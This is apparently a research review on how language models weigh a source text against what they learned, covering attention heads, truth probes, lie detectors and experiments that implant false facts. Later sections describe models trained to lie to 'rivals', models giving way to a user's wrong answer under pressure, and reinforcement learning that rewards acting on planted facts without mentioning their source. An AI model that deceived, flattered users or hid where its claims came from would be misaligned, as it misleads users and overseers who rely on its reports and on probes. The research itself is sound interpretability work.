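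Removing several heads together also gave odd results. With the coherent passage, the remembered capital started with a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten gave only 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong avoided this problem by running the model twice. They saved the outputs of chosen heads in an undisturbed first run, then added scaled copies in the second. They chose only heads that helped, or at least did no harm, on every type of conflict in a small sample.

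A 2025 study found a single direction in a model's activations that can be adjusted to make the model rely more or less on the context. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out, about this and other earlier work, that being able to steer a model doesn't prove the same route decides its ordinary answers.

### Turning down the feed-forward blocks

Many of these experiments changed only attention heads. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies conflicting facts within a model's own memory, lists this as a limitation. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the feed-forward blocks instead. They found that a larger share of neurons in Llama 3 8B was active ($f(x \cdot k_j) > 0$) for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones, mainly in layers 20 to 29.

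They then switched off the feed-forward blocks in the eight layers with the largest differences and trained the model further to prefer answers from the passage. By their measure, faithfulness improved by an average of 6.2% on their own benchmark and 54.6% on another, which uses counterfactual passages. The extra training directly rewards following the passage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from switching off the blocks.

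The evidence that these blocks cause unfaithful answers is also weaker than it looks. To build their dataset, Huang and colleagues asked the model each question several times without the passage, took its most frequent answer and called that answer unfaithful if it conflicted with the passage. The labels therefore show whether the model's memory of a fact is correct, not whether its answers follow the passage when it is given one. Switching off the eight blocks did make the unfaithful answers less likely than in the intact model, but it could also make many other kinds of answer less likely.

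*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) instead disturbed the part of the stream that has little direct effect on the final word scores. In Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, this reduced the preference for answers from the context by up to 75% in relative terms and barely affected recall. The effect was milder in Llama 3.1 8B. In some layers, disturbing another part of the stream as a control also reduced the use of context, sometimes by more, so the effect isn't unique to this part. The logit lens relies on the final scoring step, so it would largely miss information held in the part of the stream that has little direct effect on the scores. That may be one reason searches for a few decisive heads work less well in newer models.

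### Testing the early findings on 31 models

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book and which sport an athlete plays. Using the logit lens, they found that the remembered and planted capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network, in every model family. This agrees with Ortu and colleagues' finding that the two compete in later layers, though the lens is a poor test of the early ones.

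Larger models generally gave more remembered answers, as Yu and colleagues had found. This is partly because they know more. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the set without help, so their use of the planted author isn't evidence that they prefer the text. For capitals and official languages, all but the smallest models knew at least 85% of the answers, so on those questions the text did conflict with what they remembered.

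Post-training had no consistent effect. It reduced remembered answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and increased them by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral 3, an open model from Mistral. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the usual chat format, so these figures may not match how the assistants behave in use.

### How well known the fact is

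A fact that occurs often in training should leave a stronger memory. Yu and colleagues found that models kept to the true capital more often for countries that appeared more often in Pythia's training data. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of this kind in 17 of 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3 32B. One explanation is that a model trained on enough text learns even rare facts securely. Another is that the general word counts they used to estimate how common a country's name is don't match Qwen's private training data.

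Whether a model follows the text also depends on when and how the text is presented. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found that most current models follow a single contradicting passage, even for well-known facts. In another test, the models answered first and then saw the passage, introduced as a new source that disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then followed the passage 85.1% of the time, down from 99.1%, and GPT-5.5 followed it 84.0% of the time, down from 98.4%. In this test, how famous a fact was affected all five models. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false claim for 84.6% of the obscure facts but only 53.8% of the famous ones.

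The paper treats this as the model's memory becoming active. But the model's earlier answer is also in the context, where copying heads can use it, so the test can't distinguish a stronger memory from copying of that answer. Either way, someone who asks an assistant when the bridge opened and then pastes in the article for a summary may be more likely to get 1932 in the summary than someone who only pastes the article.

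Studies disagree on whether models are more likely to use an answer planted in the text when it is famous. Yu and colleagues found that models used a planted city less when it was common, but Longpre and colleagues found that models followed the text more when the planted name was famous.

Facts that change over time may be a special case. Augenstein reports that models resisted new context more for changeable facts than for fixed ones, and that changeability predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. This is unfortunate, because changeable facts are the ones a current document is most likely to have right, as with Argentina's World Cup wins. *Three Regimes* measured change by the number of edits to a fact's Wikidata entry and found no such effect. But most of its facts were fixed, such as who directed a film, so the edit counts probably reflected editors' activity more than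 changes in the facts.

### How the passage supports the claim

Models are more likely to adopt a false claim when a coherent passage supports it than when it appears in a bare sentence. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, a coherent passage increased the use of the planted answer in all 31 models, typically by 19 percentage points. *Three Regimes* uses coherence to reconcile older studies. Models kept their own answer about 47% of the time when Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, but they followed the false answer about 96% of the time when other researchers had a model write a fluent passage supporting it. After a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still fits the original name, which gives the model clues to the right answer.

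A wrong date in an otherwise accurate article resembles a swapped name, while an article that tells a false story throughout resembles the fluent passage. If these results carry over to summaries, a model would be more likely to correct a single error than an entire false story.

A text can lead a model to choose a false answer without giving any reasons for it. When the text stated a false capital twice, every Pythia model chose it at least 85% of the time. More surprisingly, placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised how often Pythia 2.8B gave the false answer from 29% to 93%. The paragraph contained no evidence about capitals, so "persuasion" is the wrong word for this effect. The same paragraph lowered the rate by up to 38.8 percentage points in one Ministral model, and nobody has a good explanation for either result.

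A denial doesn't reliably stop copying either. Changing the claim to say that the capital is not London left the smallest Pythia model favouring London about as often, but reduced the largest model's choice of London by 42 points. Heads that copy a word can raise its score whether the source asserts or denies it, so another part of the network has to account for the "not", which larger models evidently do better.

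### Where the claim appears and how the request is worded

With the plant-cell text, Pythia 2.8B preferred the planted capital 92.5% of the time when the text separated the false claim from the question, and 40.7% of the time when the claim came immediately before the question. This is the opposite of what would happen if copying depended mainly on recent words. When the surrounding text consisted of true statements about other capitals, a claim in the middle usually had the least influence. The effect of a claim's position therefore depends on the surrounding text.

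The wording of the request can outweigh all of this. Qwen3 14B almost never preferred the true capital in the standard question format. When the prompt instead ended with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", the same model, given the same false claim, preferred the true capital 95% of the time. Explicit instructions also matter. In *Three Regimes*, the five models almost always followed the document when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

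A figure for how strongly a model relies on its memory therefore means little without the prompt that produced it. Most of these prompts are also artificial. Augenstein points out that direct conflicts are rare in documents that search systems retrieve, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read. Working with real documents, her group found that models used assertive, direct text more and were less faithful to long texts.

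### Who makes the claim

In a chat, a false claim can come from a document or from the user. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these two sources in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic while a user, a document or both asserted a right or wrong answer.

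Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was usually modest. The researchers measured how much a correct assertion from each source multiplied the odds of a right answer, then divided the user's figure by the document's. This ratio averaged about 0.9, where a value below 1 means that the document had more influence. Post-training increased the influence of documents relative to users. In the Llama family, the ratio fell from 1.19, when users had slightly more influence, to 0.85.

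Most of the models accepted both corrections and errors. When a model's own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct assertion 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the source. When its own answer was right, it resisted a wrong assertion only 31% to 41% of the time. The models work out their answers to the arithmetic questions rather than recalling them, so these rates don't transfer directly to names and dates.

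The difference between users and documents nearly disappeared when the assertions read more naturally. The ratio was about 0.85 on both datasets when the assertions were bare statements of the answer. It rose to 0.97 for common sense and 0.99 for arithmetic when they were sentences that fitted the question's context. Similarly, in Kwon's tests of stored notes, naming an ordinary user as the source rarely made models more cautious. Labelling the source of a claim seems to have little influence on models compared with the claim itself.

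### Choosing what to include

Nearly all of these experiments end with a single word or a short answer. For example, the prompt stops at "The capital of Poland is", and the researchers compare two possible next words. A summary rarely has to state the disputed fact. If the model writes "Repairs may close the Sydney Harbour Bridge", the year in the text never competes with the year in its memory, because the model has already passed the place where a year could go. GPT-4o's summaries left out most of the altered names in the Wikipedia test, and studies of competing attention heads can't explain those omissions.

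Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, study something closer to this problem. They gave seven models several passages that conflicted with each other, and for some types of conflict asked for a summary that covered every side. They estimated each passage's contribution by using a separate model to measure how much more likely the summary became when that passage was present. In one task, the passages described different people or things with the same name. There were about three passages on average, but the first accounted for 69% of the contribution to Llama 3.1 8B's summaries.

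A summary can be faithful to its sources but still unbalanced. When gpt-oss-20b summarised passages with opposing viewpoints, the passages supported 92.5% of the claims in its summaries, but the model drew on them unevenly. Yang and colleagues conclude that this bias arises mainly when the model selects material. Their measure of balance agreed with human judgements about as well as two people agreed with each other, but people agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The conflicts were between passages, so the study doesn't show whether a model leaves out a claim because the claim contradicts what the model learned in training.

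Circuit studies of summarising itself are rare. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, compared a model before and after training on summaries. The middle layers changed most, and 62% of the attention heads became focused on fewer words, as one would expect if the model had learned to select material. However, the comparison involved no planted errors, and nobody has yet traced how a network comes to leave out a claim that contradicts what it would have answered from memory.

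## Does a model that repeats a false claim still register it as false?

When a summary repeats the false claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, the output doesn't show whether the model's activations carried any sign that the year was wrong. The scores the model gives to competing words don't show this either, because a high score for "1923" means only that the model is likely to write it. Researchers have therefore looked for a truth direction, along which the model's activations for true and false statements separate.

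### Finding a truth direction

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build the simplest kind, researchers give a model statements they know to be true or false and record the activations at one layer. They then subtract one average from the other:

$$\theta = \bar{x}_{\text{true}} - \bar{x}_{\text{false}}$$

The result, $\theta$, points from the false statements towards the true ones. The probe scores a new statement with activations $x$ by multiplying the matching numbers in $\theta$ and $x$ and adding the products. The function $\sigma$ turns this score, $\theta \cdot x$, into a probability that the statement is true.

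Real activations are long lists. LLaMA-13B's have 5,120 numbers, which a companion page to *The Geometry of Truth* reduces to two so that readers can see them on a chart. Two invented numbers per statement are enough to show the method:

| Statement | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 3) | 18 |
| Two plus two is four | (4, −1) | 22 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−2, 1) | −10 |
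| Two plus two is five | (−4, −3) | −30 |

The activations for the true statements average (3, 1) and those for the false ones average (−3, −1), so $\theta$ is (6, 2). If "The bridge opened in 1923" has activations (−1, 2), its score is −6 + 4 = −2, and the probe gives it a 12% probability of being true.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced this kind of probe and concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activations. Their probes worked on sets of statements not used to build them. Moving a false statement's activations along this direction made the models more likely to label it true, so the direction had some effect on the output.

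An earlier method needed no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, answered each question with both "Yes" and "No" and looked for a direction that treated the two answers as opposites. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions, training reduces

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

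The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

### What else a probe might measure

In the toy example, the second number also differs between the true and false statements, though less than the first, so the probe gives it some weight. Suppose this second number measures how often people repeat a claim. A popular myth with activations (−1, 5) would score 4, and the probe would give it a 98% probability of being true.

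Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, raised this objection to probes in general. Many properties correlate with truth in a set of examples, including being widely believed, and a probe that separates true examples from false ones may be detecting any of these properties. They also tested two existing methods, one of them by Burns and colleagues, on LLaMA 30B. Both failed on negated versions of the statements, even after training that included negations. Later researchers handled negation by using two directions instead of one, but their probes may still be detecting a property other than truth.

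In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and facts within fiction. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. These probes performed close to chance when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, but a probe trained on all the examples together handled these cases too. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model.

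The fictional statements matter for summaries. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a novel, yet it falls on the same side as facts about the world. This direction seems to separate what fits the relevant body of text from what doesn't. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing activations along the most general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. A probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use to decide what to write.

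### Why a text predictor might track truth

Tracking whether statements are true could help a model predict the next word, even though the task doesn't obviously require it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

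They trained small transformers on pairs of facts to test this. In each pair, both facts were true with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both were random. Ideally, working out which type of pair it is reading saves the model

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when it predicts the second fact. This is a full bit if half the pairs are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. A truth direction appeared even at 99%, though late. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training and began to separate true from false pairs after about 7,500.

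In the simplest version, after "The capital of France is Rome", the network takes the list of numbers representing the capital it has stored for France, Paris, and subtracts the list representing Rome. If the stored capital and the one in the text match, they cancel and leave smaller numbers. The next step rescales every list to the same overall size, which magnifies what remains after a match, so the network predicts the next fact more confidently after a true statement. "True" here means only that the text agrees with the usual answer in the training data, so a mistake that most of the training data repeated would count as true.

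There is little evidence that real text has this pattern. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But this kind of label records whether the text presents an event as having happened. A correct sentence such as "The talks did not take place" would still contain a certain-false event, so the figures may show only that negations cluster.

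A test on Llama 3 8B supports the idea more directly. The model completed statements about which language a person speaks. After two false statements about other people, the right answer was 4.55 times less likely than after two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the difference between the average true and false activations at one layer, the right answer generally became more likely again. An article with several errors could therefore make the model less likely to give its own version of the next fact. That would fit the finding that models adopt a claim more readily from a thoroughly false passage than from a text with one altered name.

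### What a preceding text does to the signal

Most probes are built using standalone statements, but every claim in a summary follows a source text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed related sentences before a statement and recorded the probe's output. Some statements described pictures that the models couldn't see. For example, one text described four children playing in water and then said that the children were wet. The model had no prior knowledge of the picture, so the description was the main evidence for or against the statement.

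The most accurate probe of Llama 2 7B gave an average probability of 0.90 to statements that the description supported and 0.10 to those it contradicted. When the text called the description *incorrect*, the averages were still 0.81 and 0.19. People can often guess the right label in this dataset from the statement alone, which may explain part of the gap. With school science facts, the word "incorrect" had a much larger effect, moving the averages from 0.92 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40.

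For probes built from statements with no preceding text, an unrelated sentence or random characters often moved the output about as far as a relevant sentence did. Some of the apparent change in the model's assessment must therefore be noise in the probe.

In another comparison, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B responded more than the base model to whether a text affirmed or denied a sentence, at least in its later layers. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. If so, an assistant that has just read a false article may register that it is wrong less strongly than its base model would. The models are several generations old, and nobody has repeated this comparison on current assistants.

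Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change as geometry. They took four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and computed a truth vector for each statement, once with a relevant text and once without. If $v_c$ and $v_n$ are the two vectors, the angle between them is

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_c \cdot v_n}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_n\rVert}\right)$$

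Here $\theta$ is an angle, not the probe's direction. At 0° the text has left the direction unchanged, and at 90° the two directions share no component. The vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers and moved closer together in the middle ones, but never coincided. Texts that contradicted the model's parametric knowledge rotated the vector more than texts that agreed with it. In three of the models, the angle grew again in the later layers.

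A text also tended to lengthen the vector, moving the true and false activations further apart. In the final layer, this increase was statistically significant in 20 of 32 model-dataset combinations, including seven of eight for Llama 3.1 8B but only three of eight for Mistral Nemo. For texts that contradicted parametric knowledge, the length ratio was 1.20 in Llama and 0.98 in both Mistral and Qwen3 4B, so contradiction doesn't reliably move the activations closer together or further apart.

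However, the vectors may not measure truth. For each statement, Adarsh and colleagues instructed the model to write either a supporting or a refuting completion, then labelled one "true" and the other "false". Swapping the labels would reverse both vectors but leave the angle and the lengths unchanged. These figures measure how a text changes the difference between preparing to agree with a statement and preparing to disagree with it. That is relevant to rewriting, but it isn't the same as whether the network registers the statement as false.

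### A conversation that reverses the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found cases where the signal turned round altogether. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and built a probe from yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound travels through the vacuum of space. For each question they compared the probe's score $\phi$ for the right answer and the wrong one:

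$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, \text{right}) - \phi(q_i, \text{wrong})\right]$$

A negative margin means that the wrong answers lie further towards the "true" end.

A warm-up test showed how easily a probe can mislead. Lampinen and colleagues told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. The probe had apparently been detecting which answer the situation called for, which was always the true one in the examples used to build it. The researchers then rebuilt the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to separate true from false answers whether or not the model was answering in reverse.

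Even this sturdier probe reversed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant's side of the dialogue described the power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. In another, it came to say that it was conscious. After each, the margin for questions on the topic was negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly where it had been. The answers followed the same pattern. Accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, and accuracy on general questions only from 99% to 95%. (The right answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the better test.)

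A script from another source had a similar effect to a conversation the model wrote itself. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness in the script, the signal swung back and forth with the speaker. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma shifted somewhat less than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version hardly shifted at all.

Science fiction had much less effect. After a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions on the topic barely moved, even though the story appeared in the conversation as the model's own writing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal depends on the role a model is playing rather than on a change in what it has learned. Summarising a false article is arguably closer to the story, because the claims belong to someone else's text, but this is an untested guess. The researchers also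 tried only a small number of conversations.

### Reversed probes and lost information

A model can still represent the truth when a probe's output is reversed, as Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In a simple game, the prompt gives a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the real value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it gave every rival the false value.

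The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a perfectly reversed probe gets 0. On conversations with rivals, a probe built only from conversations with allies scored 0.006, while one built from both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the real value and the expected answer are always identical, so those examples can't show which of the two the probe has learned. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that follows the expected answer ranks the examples in reverse.

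The second probe had about twice as many examples, some of them from conversations with rivals, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. More importantly, the prompt contained the secret value, and the probe may have just detected a retained copy of it. With a false article, the falsehood is in the prompt and the truth is only in the weights. When Jayabahu had the model infer the value instead of reading it, no version lied reliably enough to test.

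Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to guard against the simplest form of this problem, but their probe still reversed. However, they built it without examples from the long conversations. A different direction might also separate true from false answers in those conversations, as the joint probes of Ying and colleagues did for answers that flattered the user.

Work on lie detectors suggests caution about any signal that a model registers a claim as false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models. When a prompt had induced the lie, all four worked better on more capable models. The three that relied on activations or word probabilities did far worse on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

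### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, come closest to the case of a false source. They put a false fact between markers labelled "facts" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, and gave Qwen3 8B a task that depended on it. In one example, the system prompt said that New York City was the capital of Canada and was in the Himalayas, and the user asked for an itinerary for a visit to Canada's capital. A model judge checked whether the response relied on the false fact and whether the answer or the reasoning before it named the prompt as the source.

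In the main tests, when the unmodified model went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. In a smaller test, it acted on the false fact in 30% of responses and named the prompt in roughly three quarters of those. In the other 8% of all responses, it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. Across these tests, the model usually treated the fact as something it had been given, much as a faithful summary attributes a claim to an article.

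The researchers also wanted to know what happened inside. They used the Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To make earlier layers easier to read than they are with the logit lens, this method first converts the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ with a matrix:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

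The matrix records how much a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final layer, at the same word or a later one, averaged over many texts. $W$ then turns the result into scores for the words in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations incline the model to say at some point, even if it never says them.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten entries were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The figures below are averages over the middle layers, taken just after the model had read the whole fact.

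| What the system prompt contained | Unmodified Qwen3 8B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A true fact inside the markers | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| A false fact inside the markers | 0.534 | 0.013 |
| A simple false statement inside the markers | 1.46 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| The same kind of statement without the markers | 1.74 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

The unmodified model thus showed clear signs of falsity before it began writing. The signs persisted when the researchers ran it over responses that asserted the false claim, and words related to falsity appeared well above their usual level. Another model had written those responses, so this differs from a model repeating a claim of its own accord, but it is the closest evidence on whether a model still registers a claim as false while faithfully summarising a false source.

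### Training both signs away

The trained model in the table was trained on articles, textbook passages and other documents about many invented facts. Each document was written as if its fact were true, and followed a prompt that stated the fact inside the markers. Sutradhar and Roger then tested the model on facts that were not in its training. On simple questions, the share of responses that used the fact as if it were the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. When a prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the trained model's reasoning included the sentence "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995".

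The habit of mentioning the prompt became less common but didn't disappear. It remained common in practical tasks such as fixing code. It also persisted in a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B. After training, that model acted on about 90% of the false facts, but in at most 20% of cases did it do so without mentioning the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A response earned the reward only if it acted on the false fact and never mentioned the prompt, even in its reasoning. This reduced the mentions further. But their absence, which had been some evidence that the model was treating the fact as its own, became less informative, because a model could earn the same reward by still treating the fact as someone else's claim and not saying so. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this problem.

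The Jacobian lens is better evidence, because the reward never used it and the words for falsity had already disappeared before reinforcement learning began. The researchers also fitted a new lens to each trained model to check whether training had merely moved the signal to where the original lens couldn't detect it. The difference between false and true facts inside the markers was still at most 0.004.

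The first stage of training may have weakened the lens in another way. An editing step had removed hedges and every allusion to the real facts from the documents, so the model saw nearly half a million examples in which a stated fact led to confident agreement. The lens measures what a model is inclined to say, and this training would make the model less inclined to say "false", whatever else its activations contained. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since words meaning "false" also became much rarer for statements outside the markers.

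Another limitation is that the English words Sutradhar and Roger counted include neither "fictional" nor "pretend". Gurnee and colleagues found that when an assistant plays another character, its activations can incline it towards the word "fictional". A model that had learned to play along with the markers could therefore be mistaken for one that took the facts to be true.

The models' behaviour under pressure suggests that the training did more than suppress some words. When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the unmodified model stuck to it in 0.6% of conversations, the trained model in 47%, and the model with reinforcement learning in 55%. But in the model without reinforcement learning, the lens reading for a fact didn't predict whether the model would stick to it (a correlation of 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the two were moderately correlated in the expected direction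 (−0.37). The reading is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single claim.

### A stable record, or a signal relative to context?

These results could mean that a network keeps a record of what is true but can still write something else. The game with allies and rivals fits this reading. So does opposite day, when Gemma answered wrongly but a suitable probe could still separate true from false answers. The unmodified Qwen model fits too, since it repeated a false fact while its activations inclined it towards calling the fact false.

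The other reading is that the signal measures how well a claim fits its context, and reflects ordinary knowledge when the context offers nothing else. This explains more of the evidence. Facts about Frodo count as true, a description of an unseen picture changes what counts as true of it, and the signal for one topic can reverse within a conversation while the signal for general science stays the same. In the trained Qwen model, false statements still produced some sign of falsity under the plain system prompt but almost none inside the markers, although the weights were the same.

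The two readings conflict less if the record of the fact is in the model's weights, which a false article can't alter, and the signal that a claim is false is in its activations. The network computes that signal afresh for each text, and the article, the instruction and the model's role all affect whether "opened in 1923" registers as false. A probe that finds no sign of falsity in one conversation therefore doesn't show that the fact is gone from the weights.

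A current assistant given an ordinary request to summarise an article with a wrong date probably registers the error if it learned the date well, since the unmodified Qwen model registered false facts as false and plainly fictional stories barely changed Gemma's signal. The signal is probably weaker for obscure facts and for articles that are false throughout. None of these experiments read a model's activations while it summarised a document, so we don't know whether the signal lasts until the model writes the date, or whether it is stronger in summaries that correct the date than in those that keep it.

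## Do models know facts, or only patterns in text?

Most of the experiments so far counted a fact as parametric knowledge if the model could state it without help. This test is enough to set up a conflict between a source and the model's memory, but it is easy to pass. A model could repeat "the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" just because the sentence occurred often in its training data, while a person who knows the date can do more than repeat it.

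| Test | What a model that knows the date should do |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Answer 1932 however someone words the question |
| Inference | Work out that the bridge was seven years old when the Second World War began |
| Pressure | Keep to 1932 when a user insists on 1923 |
| Belief and fact | Report that the mayor thinks it opened in 1923, and that it opened in 1932 |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

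### The same answer in other words

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and similar models on 328 phrasings of 38 relations, such as where a person was born. The models often gave a different answer when only the phrasing changed. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described a related failure, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". They asked GPT-4 questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" It named the celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but the parent's celebrity child only 33% of the time. The curse affects facts learned in training. A model can usually reverse a fact stated in the text it is given, so when it summarises, it can reorder facts from the source more freely than facts it learned in training.

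Some newer or larger models are less consistent in the facts they give than older or smaller ones. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts models gave to users from different demographic groups. Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most consistent, but the small model Qwen-Turbo did better than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

These studies looked at answers. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked at the truth signal in the activations and asked how far it depends on familiar wording. They took true and false statements and added typos or stray punctuation, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar the result was to the model by its perplexity:

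$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the tokens of the statement. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

In Llama 3.1 8B, three different methods almost perfectly separated true from false statements when the statements were simple and in their original form, each with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as perplexity rose across all four model families and all four datasets, though only very slightly in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers trained new probes on each altered set of statements, so the decline can't be explained by the fact that probes often fail on material unlike their training examples. One of the three methods used the model's own true-or-false answers instead of a probe, and its score fell too.

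The signal weakened just as fast for exam questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the signal will remain strong when the same fact appears in unusual prose.

Some of the alterations, though, change more than the style. A typo in a name can remove the information the statement was about, and machine translation can introduce mistakes. Translation also weakened the signal without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Haller and colleagues note that they didn't test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically. A rewriting model usually deals with paraphrases of this kind, and the signal may weaken less on them.

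Negation barely affected the new probes, so the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found when they tested truth probes on negated statements may have come from those particular probes rather than from the models' activations.

### Giving way to a user

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, combined the tests of paraphrase and pressure. They put 1,500 factual questions to eight small models and, for each model, kept only the questions it answered correctly in two wordings. This left 1.5% to 20.9% of the questions, depending on the model. The excluded questions include some that the model couldn't answer in any wording, so these figures don't measure inconsistency. The researchers then used scripted messages to push a particular wrong answer over four turns, starting with a plain contradiction and ending with an appeal to authority.

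Most of the models adopted the wrong answer. Llama 3.2 3B did so in 95.8% of cases. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the rate fell with size, from 89.7% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 55.4% for the 9-billion-parameter one.

A model could give way to pressure and still retain the fact. In 46 cases where Llama 3B had adopted a wrong answer, Dutta and colleagues asked the question again with different histories in the context. The model was right 16 times with the whole conversation in the context, and 42 times with only the original question and a neutral reply. When they deleted the pressure but kept the model's first, correct answer, it was right only 23 times, perhaps because the final question included an instruction to disregard earlier claims, and that answer was one of them.

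Other models recovered without a reset. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen accepted 62 wrong answers, then gave the right one all 62 times when asked again in the same conversation. Six larger models, tested separately, accepted 87 wrong answers in total and later gave the right answer 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one. So a model's agreement with a user is weak evidence about what it can still recall.

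### Implanting a false fact

The test of inference is harder to run on real facts, because a model may have read the inference somewhere as well. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this by giving Llama 3.3 70B new false facts and measuring how far they spread. One was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers compared three ways of implanting each of 24 such facts:

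- A system prompt argued for the fact. Claude wrote 20 versions, and the researchers used the most effective.
- A direct edit changed the weights of a chosen layer so that the subject ("the optimal temperature for cake baking") led to the new answer.
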